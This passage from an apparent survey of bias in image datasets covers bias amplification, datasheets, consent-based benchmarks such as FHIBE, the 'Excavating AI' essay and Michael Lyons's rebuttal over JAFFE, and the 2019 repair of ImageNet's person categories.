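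The true gap could be larger than measured, because the team used an image classifier to pick out the pictures from the 15 countries and may have left out bridegrooms the classifier failed to recognise. The cause is also uncertain. When the researchers mapped which parts of the Hyderabad pictures most influenced the wrong answers, they found the face each time, even though most of the answers were items of clothing. They did not retrain a model with more Indian weddings, which would have directly tested whether skewed data caused the errors. They did not blame the datasets' makers, who had built research benchmarks that other people later adopted for different purposes.

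Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, used software to estimate the age and sex of the faces in the contest version of ImageNet. They found that 41.6 per cent appeared female and 1.7 per cent appeared to be over 60. In the full dataset's categories of people, 31.1 per cent appeared female. They had first tested the software on the Gender Shades portraits, where it labelled every man correctly but only 69 per cent of the darker-skinned women. They knew the ImageNet results would be biased but went ahead to set a baseline for later work, so the software probably counted some of ImageNet's women as men. Categories unrelated to people were also skewed. In pictures labelled "barracouta", a fish, 94 per cent of the faces appeared male, and in pictures labelled "golden retriever" 88 per cent appeared female. A dataset maker who balanced only the categories of people would miss these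 patterns.

### How a model can exaggerate its data

If a dataset is skewed, one might expect a model trained on it to be equally skewed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found that it can be more so. They used imSitu, a collection of web photographs in which annotators had recorded the activity and who was carrying it out. For 212 activities, they calculated the share of men,

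*b* = *c*(activity, man) / [*c*(activity, man) + *c*(activity, woman)],

where *c* counts the pictures with that pairing. They compared *b* in the training pictures with *b* in the model's labels for new pictures of the same kind, and called the increase in skew bias amplification.

Men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the training pictures of cooking, but in 16 per cent of the model's labels. The model amplified the women's share by 17 points, from 67 to 84 per cent. Zhao and colleagues summarise this as a gap between women and men that grew from 33 to 68 points.

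Simple arithmetic can produce such a result. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 pictures show 67 women and 33 men cooking, and that the cook's sex cannot be made out in about half of them.

| 100 pictures of cooking | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" |
|---|---|---|
| 49 clear pictures (33 women, 16 men) | 33 | 16 |
| 51 unclear pictures (34 women, 17 men) | 51 | 0 |
| All pictures | 84 | 16 |

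Two-thirds of the cooks in the training data are women, so "woman" is the better guess for every unclear picture, and it is right 34 times out of 51. If the model labelled a random third of the unclear pictures "man", its totals would match the training data, but it would get only about 28 right on average. The model's probabilities may match the data, at two-thirds for "woman". It exaggerates the share of women because it reports only the most likely answer, which gives the highest expected accuracy.

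Cooking is an extreme case. The average amplification across all activities was 5 points, and just under half showed any. The average was 7.2 points where the training data were skewed by more than 70 to 30. For example, men made up 88 per cent of the people tuning something in the training pictures and 100 per cent in the model's labels. On MS-COCO, a benchmark of everyday objects, the average was 3.6 points.

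### Balanced data and a datasheet

These studies gave good reason to collect balanced data and document it. Buolamwini and Gebru found the highest error rates in the group least represented in public benchmarks, and within months three companies cut those errors sharply while improving their overall accuracy. Balance also removes the incentive to guess "woman" in the cooking example, because that guess is no better than "man" if half the cooks are men. Developers can check a dataset's composition before training on it, but most use data that others collected, so they depend on its documentation.

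*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) is modelled on the sheets that come with even simple electronic components and state their operating characteristics and recommended uses. Its questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. One question asks whether a sample represents the larger set, for example in geographic coverage. A candid answer for ImageNet would have warned a developer in Hyderabad about its geographic skew. Makers are also asked to state who funded the work, how much the annotators earned, and which tasks the data should not be used for. If the data concern people, makers are asked whether an ethics board reviewed the project, whether the people knew of the collection and consented to it, and whether they can withdraw.

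Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and to write the answers by hand. In trials at two technology companies, product teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. The researchers acknowledge that makers cannot foresee every use, that those who take pictures from websites often cannot learn who is in them or ask for consent, and that candid answers may expose a company to legal risk.

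Researchers have cited the proposal more than 2,000 times, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), but dataset makers have followed it much less closely. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets. Of these, 92 described the examples in the dataset, two named unsuitable uses, one mentioned an ethical review, and none analysed how the data might affect the people in them. Only two of the 38 datasets about people had information on consent. Makers usually filled in whatever the hosting site's form asked for, so a site could probably get more answers about consent by adding a field for it.

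Most of the recent evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing datasets and models, where a description page is called a card. The site held 24,065 datasets in March 2023, and *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) covers 7,433 of its cards. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found a card for 71 per cent of about a million datasets in September 2026, but did not check whether the cards had useful content. It cites a study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 cards for popular datasets, of which 3.5 per cent described the source data and 6.8 per cent had a section on bias and limitations. European Union law now requires makers of general-purpose models to publish some of this information in a summary of their training data.

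### Pictures taken with consent

Balancing a dataset requires more pictures of the people it lacks, and a company that takes those pictures from the web without permission wrongs the people it means to help. IBM faced this objection in 2019 over Diversity in Faces, a dataset of photographs from Flickr. Sony AI took a different approach with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it published in *Nature* in November 2025. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), the benchmark contains more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries and areas, who consented and were paid. Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* notes that Meta had released an earlier benchmark for fairness in computer vision, FACET, in 2023. AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), an interview with the project's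 leader, describes FHIBE as the first public benchmark of this kind that is both global and based on consent.

In *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) answer the questions that Gebru and colleagues had drawn up, starting with the dataset's purpose. FHIBE tests models across differences in people, cameras and surroundings, including lighting and distance. Researchers can therefore examine whether a model fails on darker skin or on dim pictures, which Buolamwini and Gebru could do only by singling out one country. Sony's team found that some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", and linked this to a greater variety of hairstyles. Buolamwini and Gebru had suspected something similar about the ways people present themselves as women.

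FHIBE is for testing, and it has less than 1 per cent as many pictures as the contest version of ImageNet, so it cannot replace the web as a source of training data. Its 2,000 people average about 25 per country or area, and the groups become far smaller once a researcher also divides them by age, sex and skin colour. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that auditors who compare a single gap per group with a fixed threshold will often mistake noise in small groups for bias, and miss real gaps in large ones. He proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group, and that sometimes show a group is too small to support a conclusion.

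### Bias that balanced data leaves in place

One objection to the remedy is that some bias comes from the model and from what its builders train it to do. Zhao and colleagues reduced amplification without adding any pictures. Their program checks whether the share of men in each activity across the whole test set is within five points of the share in the training data. Where men are too few, it slightly raises the score for "man" in every picture of that activity and labels the pictures again, for up to 100 rounds. On the imSitu test pictures, average amplification fell from 4.2 to 2.5 points, while the share of correct answers fell only from 24.14 to 24.01 per cent. For cooking, the men's share rose only from 16 to 20 per cent. The target was the ratio in the training data, so even a perfect correction would have left two women for every man among the cooks.

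Balancing the data may not remove bias either. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), Tianlu Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained models on pictures in which each label appeared equally often with men and with women. The models still linked labels to gender more strongly than the data did. One likely reason is that unlabelled details, such as clothing and background, still differed between pictures of men and pictures of women.

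A system's goal can also cause the problem. Ferrara describes route-finding software that keeps a whole city's traffic moving but steers all the passers-by away from the shops in one neighbourhood. Every map and travel time in its data could be accurate. A datasheet would then reveal no fault, and only changing what the software optimises would help the shopkeepers.

### The setting outside the model

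In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues argue that computer scientists who study fairness reduce a system to its inputs and outputs, and so leave out the people and institutions that determine whether its use is fair. They name five traps that follow from this. For example, a county might give its judges a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending. Engineers could make the score's error rates equal for Black and white defendants without considering how judges use it.

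The engineers fall into the *framing trap* if they treat the score as the whole system. Judges make the decisions, and if they follow high scores for Black defendants but overrule them for white ones, outcomes will be unequal even if the score's errors are equal. In the *portability trap*, a second county buys the score, but its police and courts work differently, and the errors are no longer equal there. The *formalism trap* is to let a formula stand for fairness, when a defendant may care more about being able to contest the score. In the *ripple effect trap*, the score changes the court, for instance when judges start to give predicted risk more weight than a defendant's chances of rehabilitation. The *solutionism trap* is to assume that the county needs a score at all.

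Researchers can avoid the framing trap by comparing whom judges release instead of whom the score flags. The other four traps are harder to measure, and trying to avoid all five at once raises the same problem as Crawford and Calo's social-systems analysis, which has no rule for when to stop. Gender Shades abstracted a great deal by testing one narrow task on posed portraits, which helped make its result clear enough for companies to act on within months.

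But the solutionism trap does apply to face software. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation which found that police could search the faces of at least 117 million Americans, and that African Americans were more likely than others to be searched for. Better accuracy would reduce false matches without changing whom the police choose to look up. In June 2020, during protests over police racism, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law regulating it. By then, Microsoft's gender classifier was wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of darker-skinned women in the 2018 test.

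## 2019: "Excavating AI" and the dispute over it

While companies were making their software more accurate on darker-skinned women, Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen were asking the more basic question of whether anyone can justifiably infer a person's gender, character or feelings from a photograph. They examined hundreds of image collections over two years, and in September 2019 they published the essay *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019). It accompanied Training Humans, an exhibition of training pictures at the Prada Foundation in Milan. In *Training Humans*, Paglen describes the show as a history of the images used to "recognise" people that avoids both marketing hype and tales of robot dystopia.

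### Three layers of assumptions

Crawford and Paglen divide a training set into its taxonomy, its individual categories and its labelled pictures. For each, they ask what a person would have to believe for the arrangement to make sense. Scholars had long asked this about other classification systems. Ciston, in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), points to *Sorting Things Out*, by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, and to the library scholar Hope Olson, who traced the search for one unified language in library catalogues back to at least the nineteenth century. Crawford and Paglen's own library example is the Library of Congress, which filed books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes" until campaigners won a change in 1972.

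ImageNet inherited WordNet's taxonomy, including the view of people built into it. The branch for adult bodies has only two divisions, male and female. An old term for intersex people is a subcategory of "bisexual", which is a subcategory of "sensualist".

The categories range from things that people can point to, such as "apple", to financial positions and moral judgements, such as "debtor" and "hypocrite". ImageNet represents them all in the same way, as a word with a folder of pictures. The largest folder of people was "gal", with 1,664 pictures, followed by "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate folders, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. Other folders were for "failure" and "kleptomaniac", and many had racist or misogynistic names.

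The third layer consists of individual photographs and their labels. A pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat is labelled a "snob", a child in sunglasses a "failure, loser", and a young man drinking beer an "alcoholic".

Nobody on the ImageNet team had decided that the woman was a snob. Yang and colleagues explain how such pairings could arise. A search engine returns pictures even for a word with no visible meaning, and it puts the most distinctive ones first, so a search for "Bahamian" tends to bring up people in traditional costume. Annotators shown a picture beside a word tend to agree that the two match. ImageNet required more votes for difficult concepts, but there were so many candidate pictures that some poor matches still passed.

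Crawford and Paglen also examine UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 faces that a group at the University of Tennessee collected from the web. The file names contain the labels, so a name beginning 31_1_2 marks a person recorded as 31 years old, female and Asian. Gender is coded 0 for male and 1 for female, and race is coded 0 to 4 for White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others". AICIP, the Tennessee laboratory that hosts the data, gives Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people as examples of "Others". It says that an algorithm called DEX estimated the labels and one human annotator checked them, so the ground truth for race is a guess based on appearance.

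Crawford and Paglen compare these codes to the system in apartheid South Africa, where the state put everyone into one of four racial groups by "appearance and general acceptance or repute" and sometimes reclassified people several times. The two schemes are similar in form, since both assign each person one category from a short list, but their consequences differ greatly. South African officials used the groups to control where people could live and work, whereas the Tennessee group offered its labels for tasks such as estimating age or predicting how a face will look when older. Any harm from UTKFace depends on what other people build with it.

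### IBM's measurements

IBM, one of the companies that Gender Shades had embarrassed, released a dataset called Diversity in Faces in January 2019. In a paper of the same name, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) argued that age, gender and skin colour were not enough to describe how faces vary. They chose ten sets of measurements from earlier research, including work on facial surgery and the psychology of attractiveness.

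The researchers started with 100 million Flickr photographs, kept those with a working link and a Creative Commons licence, and ran a face detector on them. A program marked 68 points on each detected face, such as the corners of the eyes. The researchers discarded faces that were too small or turned away from the camera, which left 0.97 million, and used the points to guide the measurements.

| What IBM recorded | How IBM obtained it |
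|---|---|
| Proportions | For example, the height from the top of the nose to the chin, divided by the width across the cheekbones |
| Symmetry | For example, the average difference in brightness between pixels on the left half of the face and their mirror images on the right |
| Skin colour | arctan((*L* − 50)/*b*) × 180/π, where *L* is a pixel's lightness and *b* its yellowness |
| Age and gender | Predictions by a neural network (DEX again), and separately the judgements of online workers |

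For a pixel with a yellowness of 15, the skin formula gives 53 degrees at a lightness of 70 and −34 degrees at a lightness of 40. Lightness depends on the lighting as well as the skin, so one person can get different values in two photographs. A lamp on one side of the room can also make the program measure a symmetrical face as uneven.

Crawford and Paglen object that the people on Flickr did not know their pictures were being used this way. They also see a return of craniometry, the nineteenth-century measurement of skulls, which its practitioners used to claim that white people were superior. The parallel is loose, because IBM measured faces in photographs and drew no conclusions about anyone's intelligence or character. It holds in part, though, because the measurements partly stand in for a race label that the dataset does not contain. Merler and colleagues justify measuring proportions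 partly by saying that skin colour alone is a weak predictor of race.

The essay also misdescribes the dataset. Crawford and Paglen write that IBM assembled the pictures to achieve statistical parity in skin tone, facial structure, age and gender. IBM's researchers had deliberately not selected faces by such features, and they warned that Flickr's users were not a representative group and that their set was "not completely balanced on its own". They also conceded that the age predictions were probably unfair, because DEX had learned from a narrow set of pictures. Crawford and Paglen mock the age and gender labels as the guesses of three online workers and leave out the software's predictions, although *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, lists both kinds of label. These errors do not affect the objection about consent, but they weaken the charge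 that IBM mistook parity for fairness, since IBM's researchers had not claimed parity.

### ImageNet Roulette

Leif Ryge, a programmer at Paglen's studio, built an app that let visitors see how ImageNet's person categories applied to them without browsing thousands of folders. Its classifier was trained on the pictures and labels in those categories, excluding proper nouns. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the app classified each face it found and returned the picture with a labeled box around each one. If it found no face, it classified the whole scene.

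Barry (2019), in *A Politics Of The Image*, ran Paglen's own face through the app, which labelled him "micro-economist, micro-economic expert". Keats (2021), in *To Expose The Bigotry Of AI, Artist Trevor Paglen Is Putting Computers On Trial*, reports that it labelled an Asian woman a jihadist and that people's reactions ranged from puzzlement to fury. ImageNet's makers announced that month that they were removing offensive categories. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen then said the app had "achieved its aims" and would go offline after 27 September. Paglen's *ImageNet Roulette* calls the app a provocation that now exists only as an installation in museums and galleries.

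The app showed the public what the dataset contained, but its answers are poor evidence of how deployed software treated people. Engineers mostly adapted models trained on the contest version of ImageNet, which had three categories of people, not zero as the essay claims. They usually discard such a model's list of labels, keep the part that detects shapes and textures, and train it further on a new list. A product built this way could not label a customer a kleptomaniac unless its developers had added that label. The part they keep can still carry bias, as the studies of bridegrooms and cooks suggest, but Roulette did not test for that.

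Roulette was probably also inaccurate. It always had to choose a label from a long list, so "micro-economist" could win with a probability of 2 per cent if every other label had less, and a visitor would see only the winning word. Yang and colleagues trained a standard network on 143 inoffensive categories of people, with 700 training pictures each, and it labelled only 55.9 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Roulette had far more categories to choose from. It also looked mainly at faces, although clothes and surroundings are often the best clue to what a person does. Crawford and Paglen give no error rate, and for a word like "loser" none is possible, because there is no correct answer to check against.

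ImageNet Roulette showed that standard software will attach an insult to a stranger's face if the insult is on its list of labels. About five years later, Paglen told Bauman in *Trevor Paglen on Technological Points of View* that his work with Crawford had helped to show many of the most obvious examples of bias.

### The thesis and its two readings

Crawford and Paglen argue that training sets assume that concepts such as "corn", "gender" and "losers" exist and are fixed and universal. Training sets also assume that all examples of a concept share an essence, which shows in pictures clearly enough for statistical methods to find it. Crawford and Paglen reject these assumptions and add that there is no "neutral", "natural" or "apolitical" vantage point from which to build training data. They conclude that there is "no easy technical 'fix'" in shifting demographics, deleting offensive terms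 or seeking equal representation by skin tone, because somebody still decides what the pictures mean.

The claim about essences is too strong as a description of machine learning. A classifier only needs a pattern that holds in its training pictures, and that pattern may be local and temporary. A model can learn what American bridegrooms tend to wear even if everyone involved knows that bridegrooms elsewhere dress differently. The mistake comes when other people use the model in Hyderabad as though the pattern held everywhere. A format that allows one label per picture, with no note of where the label applies, makes this mistake easy.

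The rest of the thesis can be read in a strong or a moderate way. On the strong reading, all labelling of people is arbitrary, so the label "scuba diver" has no better basis than "loser". On the moderate reading, pictures show some facts about people but not others, and datasets have treated both kinds of fact alike.

Most of the essay's examples support only the moderate reading. A picture can show a diver's mask and air tank but not a debt. Yang and colleagues accept this much, and ask whether anyone can tell from a picture that a person is a philanthropist. Their experiment also shows that a model can score well on a category even if people can't be recognised as belonging to it by sight. Their network was right about 89 per cent of the pictures in the category "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times). Search engines had returned mostly pictures of old artefacts, whose colours were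 easy to tell apart from those in pictures of living people. A model could likewise score well on "debtor" if most of the pictures were similar stock photographs.

Race is a harder case. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) reports that classifiers trained on different datasets designed for fairness agree strongly about the race of some people and disagree about others. Their agreement follows stereotypes. Among people whom an annotator had labelled White, the classifiers were most likely to agree if the person was blond. If race labels were random, the classifiers would agree no more often than chance, so the labels are not random. They may still be arbitrary in the sense that another society could have drawn the lines elsewhere, as the apartheid state did.

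The strong reading would also rule out the critics' own methods. Buolamwini and Gebru had to sort faces by sex and skin type to show that software failed darker-skinned women. Merler and colleagues used similar labels to show that lighter-skinned people made up 94.6 per cent of one face dataset, AgeDB, and 64.4 per cent of UTKFace, which was more varied than most despite its crude race codes. Crawford and Paglen write that much of the discussion of bias "misses the mark", but they offer no way to detect unequal errors without categories.

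A label can be good enough for one purpose and wrong for another. A dermatologist's rating of skin type is suitable for testing whether software fails on darker skin, but it reveals little about ancestry. For ancestry, dataset makers can ask the person in the picture. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), the *Nature* paper on Sony's FHIBE, explains that participants stated their own ancestry and could choose several regions from a list. In UTKFace, each face has one code that somebody else assigned. Sony still wrote the list, so Crawford and Paglen are right that a choice remains. But letting people describe themselves gives them a say that UTKFace's subjects never had, so a better procedure can fix part of the problem. Deleting the label "loser" fixes another part, since no model trained on the remaining labels can return it. Other labels are harder to judge,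 and Yang and colleagues wonder whether "bridegroom" carries too many cultural assumptions to keep.

### A dataset maker's reply

Crawford and Paglen had introduced their three layers with a much smaller collection, the Japanese Female Facial Expression database (JAFFE), which holds about two hundred photographs of ten women posing happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear, anger and a neutral face. Michael Lyons, who helped make it and is now a professor at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, had worked briefly on face recognition in the 1990s and left because surveillance made him uncomfortable. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020), he sympathizes with the essay's aims but argues that its main example is wrong.

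Lyons and two colleagues, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, took the pictures in 1996 to test a model of how people perceive expressions. The model described each face with filters that imitate cells in the visual cortex, and the researchers used these descriptions to calculate how similar any two pictures were. They also had 60 observers rate every picture on several scales, calculated similarity from those ratings, and compared the two measures. They found that the filters, without any labels, arranged the expressions in much the same way as psychologists who describe emotions by a few continuous dimensions instead of separate types. In the paper that introduced JAFFE, the researchers trained no learning algorithm and reported no recognition rates.

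| Crawford and Paglen on JAFFE | Lyons's answer |
|---|---|
| Its purpose is to help machines recognise and label emotions in new pictures | Its makers wanted to test a model of human perception |
| It assumes that there are six emotions and a neutral state | Nobody claimed this; the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six universally recognised expressions and any number that vary by culture |
| It assumes a fixed link between a woman's expression and her true emotional state | The documentation describes the expressions as posed |
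| It is small because its makers could not yet gather pictures from the web | Ten women were enough for the experiment, and web pictures with uncontrolled lighting and pose would have spoiled it |

The documentation also warns users that the expressions are mixed, so the single-word label on each picture is a simplification. The makers had not assumed that everyone reads a face in the same way. In later cross-cultural work with the pictures, 82 per cent of Japanese participants recognised one pose as anger, but only 34 per cent of American participants did. Lyons told a workshop in 2000 that researchers should re-examine the belief that facial expressions are universal. His cross-cultural results would have helped Crawford and Paglen, because such disagreement over the label "anger" is good evidence against fixed emotional categories.

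His other complaint concerns consent. The ten women had agreed to the use of their faces in non-commercial scientific research. Training Humans displayed more than a hundred of the pictures in Milan, and in January 2020 a second show, at a Prada fashion event in a Paris restaurant, ran them as looping animations. Nobody had asked the women or the researchers for permission. Visitors' photographs of the faces spread across social media, and the photo agency Getty Images offered one for sale that clearly showed one of the women, by then a well-known professional. She was shocked when Lyons told her, and he spent several days emailing and phoning to have it removed.

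The Prada Foundation told Lyons that the exhibitions counted as non-commercial scientific research. He disputed this, pointing to the tickets, the catalogue on sale and the fashion brand. Crawford had told an interviewer that people who saw their own face in the show could have it taken down. Lyons answered that IBM made much the same offer for Diversity in Faces, and that consent only means something if people give it beforehand. His objection is strong because "Excavating AI" condemns the use of "unsuspecting people" in datasets. Crawford and Paglen also covered the faces in the essay's ImageNet illustrations, so they knew how to make their point without exposing anyone.

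This reply refutes the essay's claims about JAFFE's purpose and its makers' beliefs. It also weakens the essay's method, because Crawford and Paglen inferred those beliefs from a list of labels when a file and an article that came with the pictures stated something else. JAFFE was also the essay's most detailed example of pictures that researchers had taken themselves, with consent. Lyons calls such collections constructed datasets, as opposed to scraped ones, and objects that the essay treats both simply as training sets. Without JAFFE, the essay's case rests mainly on collections from the web.

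The criticism of ImageNet in "Excavating AI" does not depend on the essay's account of JAFFE. Anyone could see the label "snob" beside the sleeping woman, and ImageNet's makers agreed that many of their categories of people had to be removed. Lyons himself credits the project with making ImageNet's "bizarre and demeaning" labels widely known. UTKFace's file names also match Crawford and Paglen's description.

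JAFFE did become a training set, whatever its makers intended. Lyons recounts that Zhengyou Zhang, a computer-vision researcher, heard him speak and proposed using the dataset to train a neural network to classify expressions. Lyons co-authored the resulting paper, which appeared in the same 1998 conference proceedings as the paper that introduced JAFFE. He made Zhang drop a claim that the network recognised expressions better than people. Many other researchers then used JAFFE as a benchmark.

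This later use matters more than the original purpose to people whom expression software judges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers rated a picture 4.0 out of 5 for fear and 3.6 for surprise. A classifier trained on the label "fear" is penalized for any probability it gives to surprise. Engineers who trained only on the label lost the doubt recorded in the observers' ratings. They are mainly responsible for that loss, so a fair critique of JAFFE would examine the papers that used it as a benchmark. Lyons says that most of these papers were academic exercises far from any real application, which suggests that JAFFE's direct effect on products was small.

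He also argues that no change to the labels would solve the problem that worries him most, which is the power surveillance gives the watcher over the watched. Crawford and Paglen come close to this view when they write that IBM's wider range of measurements simply makes surveillance systems more efficient.

### The journal version

The journal *AI & Society* published the essay on 8 June 2021 as *Excavating AI* (2021). JAFFE pictures appeared in the article and on the journal's home page. Lyons (2021) writes in *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist* that he complained to the publisher, Springer Nature, which temporarily took the article off the journal's website while its research-integrity team investigated. He says the team decided in August that the JAFFE pictures had to be removed.

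The journal did not retract the article. On 23 November it published *Correction to: Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021). The editor-in-chief had removed one figure because of copyright and consent concerns, updated part of another, and deleted the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose. The notice mentions no change to the list of assumptions the essay attributes to the dataset. The free version on the essay's website kept the deleted sentence.

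Lyons had first written to Paglen in November 2019. By Lyons's account, Paglen took nearly two weeks to send a vague answer, and neither Paglen nor Crawford addressed his objections in the emails that followed. On 9 September 2021, Paglen responded publicly in two tweets, calling Lyons a harasser and a phrenologist and accusing him of trying to shut down Paglen's publications. Lyons replied that he had asked for the pictures' removal under his own name and had let the Milan exhibition run to its end. Crawford and Paglen's clarifications in the correction deal with captions and figure references and do not answer Lyons's criticisms.

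## 2019 to 2021: image datasets are repaired, audited and withdrawn

ImageNet's makers accepted much of the criticism of their categories for people, and had started removing such categories before "Excavating AI" appeared. Press reports in September 2019 credited the change to ImageNet Roulette, and Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) also write, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, that the removal followed the critics' work of 2019. But Yang and colleagues began their project on 1 September 2018, disabled downloads of everything except the contest version in January 2019, and submitted their paper that August. Crawford and Paglen themselves describe the pictures of people disappearing from Stanford's servers in January 2019.

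The two groups had some contact, since the essay's acknowledgements thank Olga Russakovsky, who worked on the repair. The app may also have sped up the announcement. Yang's team published its plans on 17 September, while Roulette was in the news and before reviewers had accepted the paper.

### Sorting the words

Yang and colleagues asked 12 graduate students in their department, who came from four countries, to judge ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people. The students marked a word as offensive if it was a slur or an obscenity. They marked it as sensitive if it could hurt someone when misapplied, as words for religion, nationality or sexual orientation can, or if they would not like it applied to themselves. They judged only the word and its definition, not whether a picture could show it. They were to mark a word if they could think of any reason to leave it out.

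The students marked 1,593 words as unsafe. Judging by the team's September post, about 440 of these were offensive and about 1,150 sensitive, so most were not insults. "Orphan", "Zen Buddhist" and "Anglo-Saxon" were among them. This cautious rule excludes many harmless words to catch nearly every slur, a minor loss for a dataset meant for recognising pictures. Twelve students from one department can still overlook a word that people elsewhere find insulting, and meanings change, so the team planned to let visitors to the website report others.

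That left 1,239 words, many of which no photograph can show. To find these, Yang and colleagues borrowed a measure from psychology called imageability, the ease with which a word calls up a mental picture. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated each word from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and the average became its score. The researchers mixed in 20 test words, ten of which plainly deserved a 5, such as "nurse", and ten a 1, such as "Utopian". For each worker they calculated

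error = √(average of (*r* − *t*)²),

where *r* is the worker's rating of a test word and *t* the expected one, and they discarded everyone with an error of 2 or more. Someone who clicked 3 every time would be two points off on every test word, for an error of exactly 2, and would be out.

They also collected more ratings for disputed words, stopping once three new ratings in a row fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones. If the first four workers all chose 5, the word needed no more ratings. On average, a word needed 8.8 ratings.

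The median score was 2.60. After looking through the results, the team set the cut-off at 4 and invited other researchers to adjust it. This kept "rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20) and excluded "bookworm" (3.77) and "job candidate" (2.64).

| Categories of people in ImageNet | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Without the unsafe words | 1,239 | 577,244 |
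| Without the words rated below 4 | 158 | 133,697 |

The score does not reliably show whether a stranger could recognise a category from a photograph, which is what a dataset maker needs to know. "Daughter" received a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, probably because raters pictured their own relatives, but a photograph of a woman doesn't show that she is somebody's sister. Unfamiliar words scored low whatever they meant. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, got 1.70, while "peasant" got 3.36. Yang and colleagues consider this a minor fault because workers are also more likely to mislabel pictures of unfamiliar things.

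### Whether accuracy exposes a bad category

A category with no visible meaning may be hard for a model to learn, or easy if its pictures are stereotyped, as with the artefacts under "ancient". Yang and colleagues tested whether accuracy could identify such categories by comparing the imageability scores with the accuracy of the network they had trained on 143 of the safe categories. The network correctly labelled 63.8 per cent of the test pictures in categories that scored 4 or more, and 53.0 per cent in the others. The correlation between a category's score and the network's accuracy was *r* = 0.23, so imageability accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

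| Category | Imageability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black belt | 4.4 | 92% |
| Bridegroom | 5.0 | 40% |
| Ancient (a person of ancient times) | 2.5 | 89% |
| Conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5% |

The network did badly on bridegrooms mainly because ImageNet had two categories for them, one for a man at his own wedding and another for a man who has recently married, and it confused the two. A developer who kept only the accurate categories would still keep "ancient", so somebody has to look at the words and pictures.

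### A plan for rebalancing

The pictures that remained still showed a narrow range of people. Mechanical Turk workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age group of the people in 100 random pictures from each of the 139 categories that had enough pictures. Women were under-represented overall. The share of people with dark skin averaged 6.2 per cent, but it was 66.4 per cent for "rapper" and 34.5 per cent for "basketball player". It was 51.9 per cent for "first lady" because most of the pictures in that category showed Michelle Obama.

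Yang and colleagues decided not to publish these labels, since a wrong guess about gender or age could distress the person in the photograph. They instead proposed a web tool that would let a user choose a category and a target, such as equal numbers of men and women, and would then leave out pictures from the larger group until the numbers matched. They estimated that it could balance 131 categories by gender, 117 by skin colour or 81 by age, but that balancing by two of these at once would leave too few pictures.

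A user could compare the full category with the balanced one and work out how the team had labelled the missing pictures. To prevent this, the tool would also drop a tenth of the smaller group. In a hypothetical category with 80 pictures of men and 20 of women, the tool would return 18 of each and leave out 62 men and 2 women. A user who guessed "man" for every missing picture would be right 97 per cent of the time, so the safeguard gives little protection where a category is most skewed. Withholding the labels has another drawback, which the team concedes. Outsiders need the labels to calculate a model's error rate for each group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for face software.

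### How far the repair went

Yang and colleagues use "safe" to mean that the word itself does not offend, not that anyone can or should infer it from a person's appearance. They think labelling people by appearance might be justified to spot swimmers for safety monitoring, but they want each use weighed separately. Even the most visual categories remain skewed by the way the pictures were found. "Mother", with a score of 4.3, contains mostly women holding children, because a search engine would seldom return a picture of a mother on her own, and the workers could not have confirmed that she was one. A model trained on these pictures may well learn to recognise a woman as a mother only when she is holding a child.

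Crawford and Paglen had written that deleting offensive terms offers no easy technical fix, and the repair of ImageNet partly supports this. Twelve students and five researchers still had to decide which words were insulting and where to set the cut-off. ImageNet's makers also recommended removing 94 per cent of its categories for people, conceding that most of them did not belong in an image dataset. But the team did remove real faults, and it published its criteria, the list of unsafe categories and every imageability score, so critics can now dispute particular decisions instead of the whole project.

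The repair probably had little effect on working software, because it did not change the contest version, whose three categories of people passed both tests. Yang and colleagues also treated the privacy of the people in the pictures as outside the scope of their study.

### An audit of the people in the pictures

Vinay Prabhu, of the technology company UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, of University College Dublin, looked for people in the contest version of ImageNet as part of their audit, *Large Image Datasets* (2020). Face-detection software found people in 83,436 images. One program counted 101,070 people and another 132,201. The first classified 73,746 of them as men and 26,840 as women, with estimated average ages of 33 and 26.

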